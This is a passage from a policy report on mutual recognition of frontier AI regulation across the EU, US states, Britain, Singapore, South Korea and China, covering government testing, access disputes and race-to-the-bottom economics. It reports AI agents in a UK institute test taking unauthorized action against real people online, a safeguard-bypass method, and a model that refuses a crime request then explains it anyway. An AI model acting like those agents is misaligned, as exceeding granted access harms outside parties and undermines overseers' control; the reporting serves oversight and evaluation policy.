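|---|---|---|
| Assess risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Transfers intact | The Code covers the same main risks |
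| Explain the use of outside evaluators | Transfers intact | The Code normally requires outside evaluation |
| Protect unreleased weights | Transfers intact | The Code sets a minimum level of security |
| Publish a framework and model reports | Transfers with a clause | Require publication, with reasons for redactions |
| Report incidents | Transfers with a clause | Require copies for the state, reports on deceptive models and 24-hour warnings |
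| Pay state penalties for violations | Transfers with a clause | Make a breach of the Code a breach of state law |
| Obtain an independent audit (Illinois) | Transfers with a clause | Require an auditor to check the developer's EU framework |
| Summarize risks from internal use | Lost | The state's emergency office is the recipient, and the Code has no matching report |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Lost | The duty protects the public, and the Code has no matching ban |
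| Respect whistleblower rights | Lost | Employees need a local court to enforce them |

A clause can preserve a duty when the European system already produces something the state can use. For example, the developer already writes a framework for the AI Office, so California only has to require the developer to publish it. The last three duties have no such counterpart, so the state would have to keep its own rules in force to preserve them. This would place little extra burden on developers because these rules barely overlap with the Code.

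The EU would lose more by accepting compliance with California's law. It could require unredacted documents and reports of stolen weights as exceptions, but it would also have to restore the Code's requirements to assess manipulation, get outside evaluations and meet a minimum standard of security for weights, and extend them to models between the two thresholds. These exceptions would reproduce most of the Code. One-sided recognition by California is therefore more practical than a mutual agreement, provided that the state checks whether developers follow the Code and keeps the power to penalize those that don't.

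## Government testing of frontier models across borders

Accepting a foreign test result commits a government to less than accepting a foreign rule. Since 2024, a network of public AI institutes has been working toward tests that several governments could use and has run three joint exercises. The exercises showed that institutes must agree on many details before their scores are comparable. In 2026, access to models became the more urgent problem, as the US government twice intervened to keep new American models from foreign testers.

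### The network of government institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CAISI represents the United States, and the AI Office represents the EU. Unlike most members, the AI Office also enforces a law on frontier models.

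In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The headline of MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

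This narrower purpose suits the recognition of test results, which doesn't require members to have similar laws. However, the network appears to have no agreement requiring members to accept one another's results.

### Three joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first exercise as a "proof-of-concept" for international testing. The second exercise examined whether results changed with the language of the test and how AI graders compared with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). The third tested agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools.

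| Exercise | Led by | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, accuracy when answering from a supplied text, and performance in several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Two models with downloadable weights | More than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards |
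| July 2025 | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan | Some with downloadable weights, some without | Agents' handling of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks |

In the second exercise, the models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and AI graders did not always agree with human reviewers. For example, a model might refuse a Kiswahili request for help with a crime, then explain how to commit it anyway. A grader that looks for a refusal would pass this answer, but a person who read all of it would fail it. Translation can also make the results misleading, since a literal translation of an English prompt may describe a crime in words that local criminals would not use.

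The third exercise was mainly about methods, so its scores are a poor guide to which models are dangerous. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the exercise's cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). European officials therefore have some direct experience of how their counterparts test agents.

American officials have less of this experience. The United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, helped lead the pilot. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists every member except the United States as a participant in the second exercise. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* also lists every member except the United States for the third.

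The three exercises used different models and tasks, so they do not provide a standard margin of error that governments can apply to another country's test results. They are more useful as a guide to what two institutes should agree on before comparing results.

### Why settings must travel with a score

The number of attempts a test allows can decide whether a model passes, so two institutes could accurately report different results for the same model. In April 2026 the British institute published its tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step network attack. The model finished the attack in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, an institute that allowed only one attempt would have a 70% chance of reporting failure, while one that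 allowed ten and counted any success would have a 97% chance of reporting that the model could finish the attack.

Test results depend just as much on the tools and safeguards in place. In July 2026 the British institute's security team noticed data leaving a testing system. It reviewed 122 runs of one hacking challenge, covering several models, and found that agents in ten of them had taken unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber requests. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the institute's admission that these choices "enabled the behaviour" to some degree. A foreign regulator that received only the number of incidents might assume that ordinary customers faced the same risk.

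The same incident also produced two different rates. One is 10 runs out of 122, or about 8%. The other, from Anthropic's account of its own Mythos 5 model, is 9 runs out of 43, or about 21%. A regulator deciding whether to restrict Mythos 5 would need the 21% figure and would be misled by the 8% one.

Institutes should report each score with the tools, number of attempts, time or computing budget, and grading rule used, as well as the questions, answers and safeguards. A foreign institute can then judge whether the test is relevant to its own question. Without these details, a difference between two institutes' scores may be due more to the tests than to the models.

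When governments test a model together, neither has to take the other's score on trust. According to NIST, CAISI worked with the British institute in 2025 to find security weaknesses in OpenAI and Anthropic systems, and both companies described improvements they had made as a result. But joint testing takes more staff than accepting a finished result, and both institutes need access to the model.

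### Secret tests, private agreements and newer versions

The details needed to compare scores are often the hardest to share. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain information that would help someone build one, and its questions may reflect intelligence about a particular group. CAISI could tell a foreign government that a model had answered 60% of the questions correctly, but might be unable to share any of them. Close allies might let each other's cleared officials read the test in a secure room. Members of the network with weaker intelligence ties to the United States would probably not get this access.

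The White House completed a voluntary framework for AI cyber testing in August 2026, but its metrics and reporting requirements remained undisclosed, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026). Another government can't decide whether a test matches its own rules without knowing what the test measures.

Developers' agreements with testers are a separate obstacle. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that when CAISI added three companies in May 2026, its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated terms. Each agreement is between a company and one government, so it gives foreign institutes no access. An institute that has promised a developer confidentiality may also need the developer's permission to send test records abroad.

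Developers have reason to be careful about outside testing. RUSI (2026), a report from a British defence think tank, treats outside access as a way to strengthen assessments that also creates security risks. Every additional tester with access to an unreleased model is another person a spy could target. This risk supports strict controls on how foreign officials handle a model, such as supervised access on the developer's own computers, but it is a weaker reason to refuse them a completed evaluation record with the dangerous details removed.

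Developers can also release a new version of a model before a government has tested the old one. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. Testing Mythos 5 could still reveal weaknesses that both versions share, but it could not show how capable the newer one was.

### The June 2026 order against foreign access

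On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The government issued the order in a letter to Anthropic alone and did not publish it. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to the University of Surrey's announcement of a policy paper.

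In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had issued the directive because it had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Before the launch, the British institute had helped the company, the US government and private testers attack the same safeguards.

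Britain did not get an exception despite that work. The Next Web reported that the British government asked for one and that a source close to President Trump put the odds at "zero". ENISA lost its access too, while some companies that had tested an early version of Mythos kept theirs, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

On 26 June, Anthropic said it could release Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American companies and agencies. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day.

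The order lasted only 18 days, but a similar one could interrupt a foreign evaluation. It could also disrupt an American evaluator, because the nationality rule would exclude foreign citizens on its staff. And it could now put a developer in conflict with European law. If the US government forbade access that the Commission had requested under the AI Act, the developer would have to disobey one of them or withdraw the model from Europe.

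Foreign testers faced further limits in September. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before release, the first time a developer had withheld a major model from it. Anthropic did not explain why. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers. A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies and this has been our policy", according to Kelly. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House made the request because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure first.

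The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This restored the earlier practice but gave Britain no right to early access. The University of Surrey's paper recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other and stop depending on commercial contracts. A recognition agreement would need such a guarantee and a rule suspending recognition if one side cuts off the other's testers.

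### Evaluators inside the companies

A private evaluator could give several governments the same evidence without waiting for them to share it with each other. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR had received nearly the same access as Anthropic's employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

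OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators can learn things that an institute testing a finished model would miss, such as whether staff ignored a warning or how the company uses a model it has not released. OpenAI's arrangement brings in several organizations with different methods, so one may notice what another overlooks. Anthropic's arrangement gives METR more freedom to investigate problems it finds. METR works at both companies, which could make its findings easier to compare.

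Several regulators could use one such report as evidence, but the redactions limit how far they could rely on it. If a company removed the description of a successful attack on its safeguards, the AI Office could not tell whether the weakness also affected European users. A regulator that waited for an evaluator's published account could also learn of an incident weeks after the state reporting deadlines.

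The simplest remedy would be to give regulators the full report in confidence and publish a shorter version. Every regulator should receive the same full text, because otherwise two governments might believe they had relied on the same evidence when one had seen much less. The evaluator should also be free to tell regulators if the company had narrowed the scope of the evaluation or refused a request.

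Even a complete report would come from evaluators who work under agreements with the company they examine, whereas a bank examiner works for a public authority. If several governments relied on METR alone, they would also share its mistakes, much as EASA took on the FAA's mistake by relying on its finding about the 737 MAX. A regulator could reduce this danger by repeating a few of the most important tests itself or asking its own institute to do so.

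### Proposals for common rules and a monitoring body

Finland and Norway have proposed a more permanent solution. In their statement of 21 September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

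Leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the published text. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The published list of signatories includes five of the testing network's ten members (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore) but not the United States, Britain, France, Japan or South Korea.

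Britain has its own plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
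- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These aims are too general to support recognition. Two governments could both endorse independent checks even if one required a full evaluation and the other accepted a short review of documents. The British institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Those standards may matter more if they specify attempts, tools and grading, because governments could then use them as a common basis for accepting scores.

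Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is also seeking international agreement before passing a dedicated law of its own. For now it can offer other governments its institute's expertise, but it has no frontier AI law for them to recognize. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth".

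In November, Britain and Norway said they would share good practice in testing, but their joint statement creates no legal obligations (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and leading AI companies also pledged in Paris that month to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents.

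The main obstacle to a common body is the United States. The Trump administration prefers agreements with individual partners to decisions by large groups of countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. It may therefore see foreign institutes that depend on early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

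Supporters reply that the United States would benefit too. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says that the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI, so excluding it could leave American officials with less evidence. Chatham House similarly argues that shutting out allied institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a worldwide crisis made possible by AI. Britain's institute has also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026), which is a reason to want more than one competent team looking for failures.

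The US government can reasonably want to repair its own systems first when a new model can find serious software flaws, but this justifies a short head start, not the exclusion of allies. An agreement could give CAISI exclusive access to a model for a fixed period and then guarantee allied institutes enough time to test it before release.

The objection to foreign control is stronger against a body with powers of verification than against shared test methods, which would leave each government free to decide how to respond to a result. A new institution could begin with shared methods and downloadable models, as the network did in February 2025, because anyone can test those models without the US government's permission. It could test the most capable American models before release only if their developers agreed and the US government did not object.

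## Singapore, South Korea and China

Singapore, South Korea and China differ in how closely their AI controls match American and European ones. Singapore belongs to the international testing network, relies mainly on voluntary frameworks, and has compared one of them with American guidance item by item. South Korea also belongs to the network and has a binding law that uses the same computing threshold as California. China is not a member, and its authorities review AI services, including their political content, before the public can use them.

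### How a crosswalk works

A crosswalk is a table that matches the clauses of one framework with those of another, so a company that has followed one can see how much of the other it may already have covered. In October 2023, Singapore and the United States published a crosswalk between AI Verify, Singapore's voluntary framework for testing AI systems, and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It was the first joint mapping either country had completed with another government, according to *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, an announcement by Singapore's MDDI.

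AI Verify combines technical tests with a checklist. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 checks under 11 principles, such as transparency, safety and security. For each check, the company gathers evidence and answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The framework has no pass mark, according to *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* by FPF, a think tank on data and AI policy. In their 2023 crosswalk, the Singaporean and American governments compared procedures. FPF says the crosswalk left out AI Verify's technical tests because the American framework had no equivalent.

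The first crosswalk, NIST (2023), was also very broad. It matches a single American category, on evaluating AI systems for trustworthy characteristics, with entries under all 11 of Singapore's principles. NIST (2025) is more precise, matching individual actions in NIST's guidance on generative AI with individual checks in AI Verify, which Singapore had just updated to cover generative AI.

### One row of the table

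One row of the 2025 crosswalk matches an American action numbered MS-2.7-007 with a Singaporean check called Safety 4.1.1.

The American action is red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. NIST recommends testing whether the model will help attack other systems, for example by writing malicious code. It also recommends testing how well the model resists attacks such as hidden instructions in the text it reads, corrupted training data, and attempts to copy it.

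The *AI Verify Testing Framework* calls for regular tests of safety and possible harms, such as made-up facts and toxic language. A company chooses suitable benchmarks, runs them along with red-teaming, and keeps the results. People such as the product manager or the risk team then decide whether the scores are acceptable.

Suppose a bank's staff try 200 prompts on a customer service chatbot, hoping to provoke insults or false statements, and the product manager accepts the results. The bank could reasonably tick "yes", the same answer a company would give after spending a month on every attack in NIST's list. The crosswalk would then link the bank's answer to the American action on cyberattacks, although nobody had asked the chatbot for malicious code or tried to hijack it with hidden instructions.

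The same Singaporean check appears beside eight other American actions, including searching for leaks of personal information and measuring bias. A foreign regulator who saw only the "yes" could not tell which of the nine actions the company had carried out.

This problem remains even when the wording is nearly identical. Under both frameworks, companies should make sure that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) does not compromise a model's safety and security controls. Neither entry specifies how many prompts to try, how skilled the attackers should be, or how large an increase in harmful answers is acceptable.

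Singapore has separate guidance on these questions. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from IMDA, the agency behind AI Verify, discusses how much testing different uses require and how to decide whether a score is good enough. But it was written for applications built on language models, such as the bank's chatbot, and not for certifying frontier models.

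A crosswalk can still save work by showing a regulator which documents to request. To support recognition, it would also need a column listing the evidence still missing, much as Singapore and Japan did for device labels. For red-teaming, that column could list a record of attempts to obtain malicious code and to hijack the model.

### South Korea's duties for the largest models

The United States also has a crosswalk with South Korea, in which NIST (2024) matches its framework with 67 items in a Korean guidebook on trustworthy AI. But South Korea now has a binding law as well, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. In *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, Jie (2026) called South Korea the first country to formally establish safety requirements for frontier AI, although the EU's requirements had applied since August 2025.

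*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes how South Korea initially moved toward an EU-style law covering many sectors. The resemblance is clearest in the list of "high-impact" uses, which, like the EU's high-risk list, includes hiring, loan decisions and biometric analysis by the police (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, CSET translation, 2025). However, South Korea chose the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP for the largest models instead of the EU's 10^25.

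Computing power is only one of three conditions for the Korean duty. The model must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights, according to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a note by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. A model could therefore count as a frontier model in California but fall outside the Korean duty. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that no model yet met the computing threshold, but a few have since passed it.

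A company with such a model must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, and set up a system for managing them. It must send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The ministry's guidelines, summarized in Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*, also cover how to report safety incidents externally, but they are only a reference to help companies comply.

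Some foreign companies must also name a local representative. This applies to a company that has no address or office in South Korea and meets any one of these conditions, which International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* sets out for American exporters:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
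- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year;
- a fine for disobeying an order from the ministry to stop or correct a violation.

The representative submits the safety results for the largest models and helps the company with its duties on high-impact AI. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, criticizes the law's "blunt regulatory triggers". The thresholds for naming a representative are a poor measure of danger. They could require one from a large foreign retailer with a simple shopping assistant but not from a small laboratory with a much more dangerous model.

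The penalty for failing to name one is at most 30 million won (about $20,000), which would hardly deter a frontier developer. The ministry is also deferring most investigations and fines until at least January 2027, except in serious cases such as loss of life.

Compliance with foreign rules does not appear to count as compliance with the act. When the Ministry of Science and ICT drafted the act's detailed rules, it proposed to treat some duties as met if a company complied with certain other Korean laws for particular sectors. A developer could send the ministry a risk assessment written for the EU Code or for California, but the ministry would still judge it under Korean law.

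The local representative could still make recognition easier. A government that relies on foreign evidence needs someone it can question, and fine if necessary, when the evidence turns out to be false. A treaty could meet this need through help from the other government's regulator. South Korean law already meets part of it, although the fines would need to be much larger.

### China's review before public release

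China's main control comes before a service reaches the public. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI. They require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe these as systems influencing public opinion or social order.

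The company assesses its own service or hires someone to do so, then submits the results to the administration's provincial office. Officials can test the service before it goes on the public list of approved services, so the filing works much like a license. The measures don't cover models that a company uses only internally, so Chinese regulators may learn less about unreleased models from this process than California does from its summaries of internal use.

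The assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard developed from a 2024 technical document that listed 31 risks in five groups. The first covers violations of "core socialist values", including content that incites people to overthrow the state or harms the country's image. It also covers terrorism, violence and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

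The 2024 document required a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Reviewers had to check the answers to at least 1,000 of them and find at least 90% acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The document mentioned biological weapons, and models that deceive people or copy themselves, only in its introduction, as long-term risks that companies should watch.

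| Chinese control | Similar control elsewhere | Could another government use the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Test for discriminatory answers | AI Verify's fairness checks | Yes, with the questions and separate scores for each risk |
| Refuse help with terrorism or violence | The testing network's 2025 exercise on violent crime | Yes, on the same condition |
| Label AI-generated content | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, as a technical check that the label works |
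| Protect personal information | EU data protection law | As evidence only, because the legal duties differ |
| Refuse content that challenges the state or the socialist system | None in the EU or the United States | No |
| Watch for weapons and loss of control | EU Code and California's SB 53 | Hardly, because the 2024 document set no specific tests |

Other governments would treat the political results as a possible problem. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square performs well under the Chinese rules, but users in Europe would regard the refusal as censorship. If a developer also trained the model to steer political conversations, the AI Office might want to examine it for harmful manipulation.

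The Chinese rules may soon change. *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026), from the news outlet ifeng, reports that China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Other governments cannot compare a promised law with their own, but Chinese lawmakers could make later comparison easier by putting tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control in a separate standard from the rules on political content.

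### What recognition between rivals would need

China and the United States already accept some of each other's technical work. Accreditation bodies in both countries have signed ILAC's arrangement on testing laboratories, which depends on visits by each other's experts. But neither government would readily let the other's experts into a data center that holds the weights of its best models. The FCC paused its device label program over a testing company's ties to China, and in 2026 the US government temporarily kept even British testers away from new models.

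An agreement would therefore need tests whose results each side could check for itself. Such checks are easiest when a model's weights can be downloaded. In 2025, CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek by running its own copies, so it did not need China's help. A Chinese institute could do the same with an American model that anyone can download.

But most leading American models run only on their developers' servers, while many leading Chinese ones can be downloaded. An agreement limited to downloadable models would subject Chinese developers to more scrutiny than American ones, and China might reasonably object.

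For models that nobody can download, the two sides could use a host that both trusted more than they trusted each other, perhaps an institute in Singapore. The test might work as follows:

1. Each government writes half of the questions. Before the test, it gives the other a digital fingerprint of each question, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the wording.
2. The host's staff put all the questions to the model and report separate scores for each half.
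3. The host picks some of the less sensitive questions at random, and the governments reveal them. Each side checks them against the fingerprints.

This would show that neither side had rewritten those questions after seeing the answers, but not that the developer had supplied the model its customers use. To confirm that, the host would need to repeat some of the questions on the public service or get the developer's permission to inspect the system. The host would also become an attractive target for spies from both countries.

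### Sharing warnings without sharing rules

Wasi and colleagues propose that AI systems carry a standard, machine-readable summary of their risks across borders, while each jurisdiction keeps its own legal thresholds. This avoids the question of whose law is better. Their core measurements are bias, energy use and the sources of training data, so a regulator concerned about biological weapons or hacking would need other measurements.

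The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with two Chinese co-leads and one from the University of Cambridge, calls for comparable evaluations, checks on whether companies keep their safety commitments, and joint incident reporting. It examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report does not represent the Chinese government's position, and it leaves out military AI, which is a large part of what the two governments fear from each other.

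The case for narrow sharing is much stronger for warnings than for assurances of safety. Suppose a Chinese institute tells CAISI that a popular downloadable model will explain how to make a virus spread more easily if the user phrases the request in a certain way. CAISI can test this on its own copy, so the United States doesn't have to accept Chinese law or trust a Chinese inspector. If the warning is false, CAISI's staff have lost a few hours. If it is true, they can alert the developer and the companies that host the model.

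If the Chinese institute instead said that a model was safe, CAISI would have to repeat the whole evaluation to confirm this, so the statement would save CAISI no work. Each government also has an interest in making its own country's models look safe and less reason to invent dangers in them, so its warnings about its own companies' models are especially believable.

Sceptics have good objections even to sharing warnings. A useful warning often has to explain how to make the model misbehave, and the government that receives it could exploit the weakness before anyone repairs it. If the model is downloadable, a complete repair may be impossible. American officials might also wrongly relax if China sent no warnings for six months, when Chinese officials had in fact found weaknesses and kept them secret.

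The results of technical checks are also hard to separate from the system that produced them. Under the 2024 Chinese document, a model could give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still meet the 90% threshold. All 100 might concern one danger that mattered greatly abroad, while correct refusals of political questions kept the overall score high. If a foreign government used any part of a Chinese assessment, a company could also advertise this as approval of the whole assessment.

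Governments could address some of these objections by exchanging results for each risk separately, stating that they do not endorse each other's laws, and giving the developer a short period to limit the damage before they pass on the details of an attack. These terms would not make anyone report honestly, but a warning that the recipient can test is useful even from a government that hides other warnings.

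Rivals would find it harder to share reports of theft. If hackers stole an American model's weights, the United States might suspect China, and notifying Beijing could reveal how much the investigators knew. The two countries could therefore start by exchanging warnings about dangerous capabilities in downloadable models, which threaten both of them, and leave out reports of stolen weights.

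## Does recognition lower standards?

A common objection to mutual recognition is that it starts a race to the bottom. If approval in one jurisdiction gives access to every market, developers look for the cheapest approval, and governments loosen their rules to attract them. Economic models show how this can happen, but studies of car emissions found that strict rules spread from large markets to smaller ones. American states have weakened several frontier AI bills, though recognition can't be the direct cause, because no state accepts another's rules.

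### A race to the bottom in numbers

Suppose a developer wants to sell a model in two jurisdictions, North and South. Each jurisdiction can require careful testing and safeguards, which cost the developer $10 million, or a quick check, which costs $2 million. Each can expect $5 million of harm from the model after careful testing and $15 million after a quick check. Assume for now that the developer adds safeguards separately for each market, so careful testing in North protects only people in North.

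Without recognition, the developer needs both approvals. If South switched to a quick check, the developer would save $8 million but South would suffer $10 million more harm. If South's government weighed the savings against the harm, it would keep careful testing, and so would North. The developer pays $20 million and the two populations suffer $10 million of harm.

With recognition, one approval is enough. If both governments keep careful testing, the developer pays for it once and saves $10 million. But in this example an approval also brings jobs, taxes and fees worth $24 million to the jurisdiction the developer chooses. While the rules are the same, each side has an even chance of being chosen, which is worth $12 million on average. If South switches to a quick check, it can count on the full $24 million, an average gain of $12 million. That is more than the $10 million of extra harm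 it suffers, so it switches.

North suffers the extra harm too, because it must accept South's approval. Its careful testing no longer protects anyone, because the developer doesn't use it. By loosening its rule, North can win back half the business without adding to the harm. Both jurisdictions end up with quick checks, and together they are worse off than they were without recognition.

A floor, a minimum standard that both sides must keep, limits the race to lower standards. One floor in the table requires a $7 million test and leaves $7 million of harm in each jurisdiction. A weaker one requires a $4 million test and leaves $13 million of harm in each. The totals exclude the $24 million because the two sides only compete over how to share it.

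| Situation | Cost of testing | Harm in both jurisdictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recognition, careful testing | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Recognition, both keep careful testing | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Recognition, both switch to quick checks | $2 million | $30 million | $32 million |
| Recognition with a $7 million floor | $7 million | $14 million | $21 million |
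| Recognition with a $4 million floor | $4 million | $26 million | $30 million |

The higher floor keeps nearly all the benefit of recognition, although it is weaker than careful testing. The lower floor saves nothing overall. Whether the two sides race to loosen their rules also depends on how much the business is worth. If it were worth $18 million, South would gain only $9 million on average by loosening first, less than the extra harm, so neither side would have a reason to do so.

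### What economists found

*A Comparative Institutional Analysis of Agreements on Product Standards* (Costinot, 2008) compares recognition with national treatment, the World Trade Organization principle that a country must treat imports no less favorably than its own products. The importing country sets the rule under national treatment, while the exporting country sets it under recognition.

The model has two identical countries with one company each. Both companies sell in both countries, and each can make a clean product or a cheaper one that pollutes wherever people use it. Each government cares about its own consumers, its own company's profits and pollution at home. Under national treatment, governments regulate too readily because they ignore the foreign company's lost profits. Under recognition, they regulate too late because they ignore the pollution their own company's exports cause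 abroad.

Costinot's equations show how large these errors can be. Suppose the clean product costs 10 cents more to make and no buyer would pay more than $1. The two countries together would benefit from requiring it once the dirty product causes about 13 cents of harm per unit. Governments would require it at 9.5 cents of harm under national treatment, but not until about 30 cents under recognition. Costinot therefore prefers national treatment when countries trade many goods that cause a lot of harm.

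This race to the bottom occurs only if governments are willing to sacrifice some of their consumers' interests to raise their company's profits. They won't do so in every kind of market, but Costinot expects the race wherever governments give company profits enough political weight.

Grossman, McCalman and Staiger (2021), in *The “New” Economics of Trade Agreements*, reached a more favorable conclusion about recognition for products that affect only their buyers. In their model, companies adapt products to local tastes and pay extra for each additional version. Recognition then gives the best outcome for the two countries together, provided each government can set at least two standards, one suited to home sales and one to exports. National treatment does not achieve this, because governments use their standards to drive out foreign companies.

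Recognition fails in this model when one person's purchase harms other people, even if the harm stays within one country. A government can attract companies by slightly loosening its standard for exports, while foreigners suffer the harm. Grossman and colleagues suggest that countries negotiate standards directly for products that cause severe harm and recognize each other's standards for the rest, with exceptions where a government can prove harm.

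The worst dangers of frontier models clearly extend to people who don't use them. For example, a model could help start an epidemic that kills people who never used it. Recognition suits qualities that mainly affect the user, such as how well a chatbot writes in Portuguese, but governments have little reason to regulate those.

### When harm crosses borders

In both models, a product does harm only in the country where people use it. That assumption fails for frontier AI, because someone in South could use an AI model to attack a hospital's computers in North.

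Suppose that half the harm from using the model in each jurisdiction falls on the other. Even without recognition, South would then bear only $5 million of the extra $10 million of harm from a quick check, while still saving the developer $8 million, so it might loosen its rule. North could require careful testing for every model sold at home and still be harmed by the version sold in South.

Refusing to recognize another government's approvals therefore protects people less from a dangerous AI model than from a dangerous power saw. Governments need common minimum standards for the most serious risks even if they never recognize each other's approvals. Grossman and colleagues left cross-border harm out of their analysis because it creates an obvious need for international cooperation.

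Costinot argued that cross-border harm would leave the basic incentives unchanged and might even make national treatment work better. Governments tend to regulate too much under national treatment, and ignoring harm to foreigners would partly correct this by leading them to regulate less. But for catastrophic risks, they could easily end up regulating too little.

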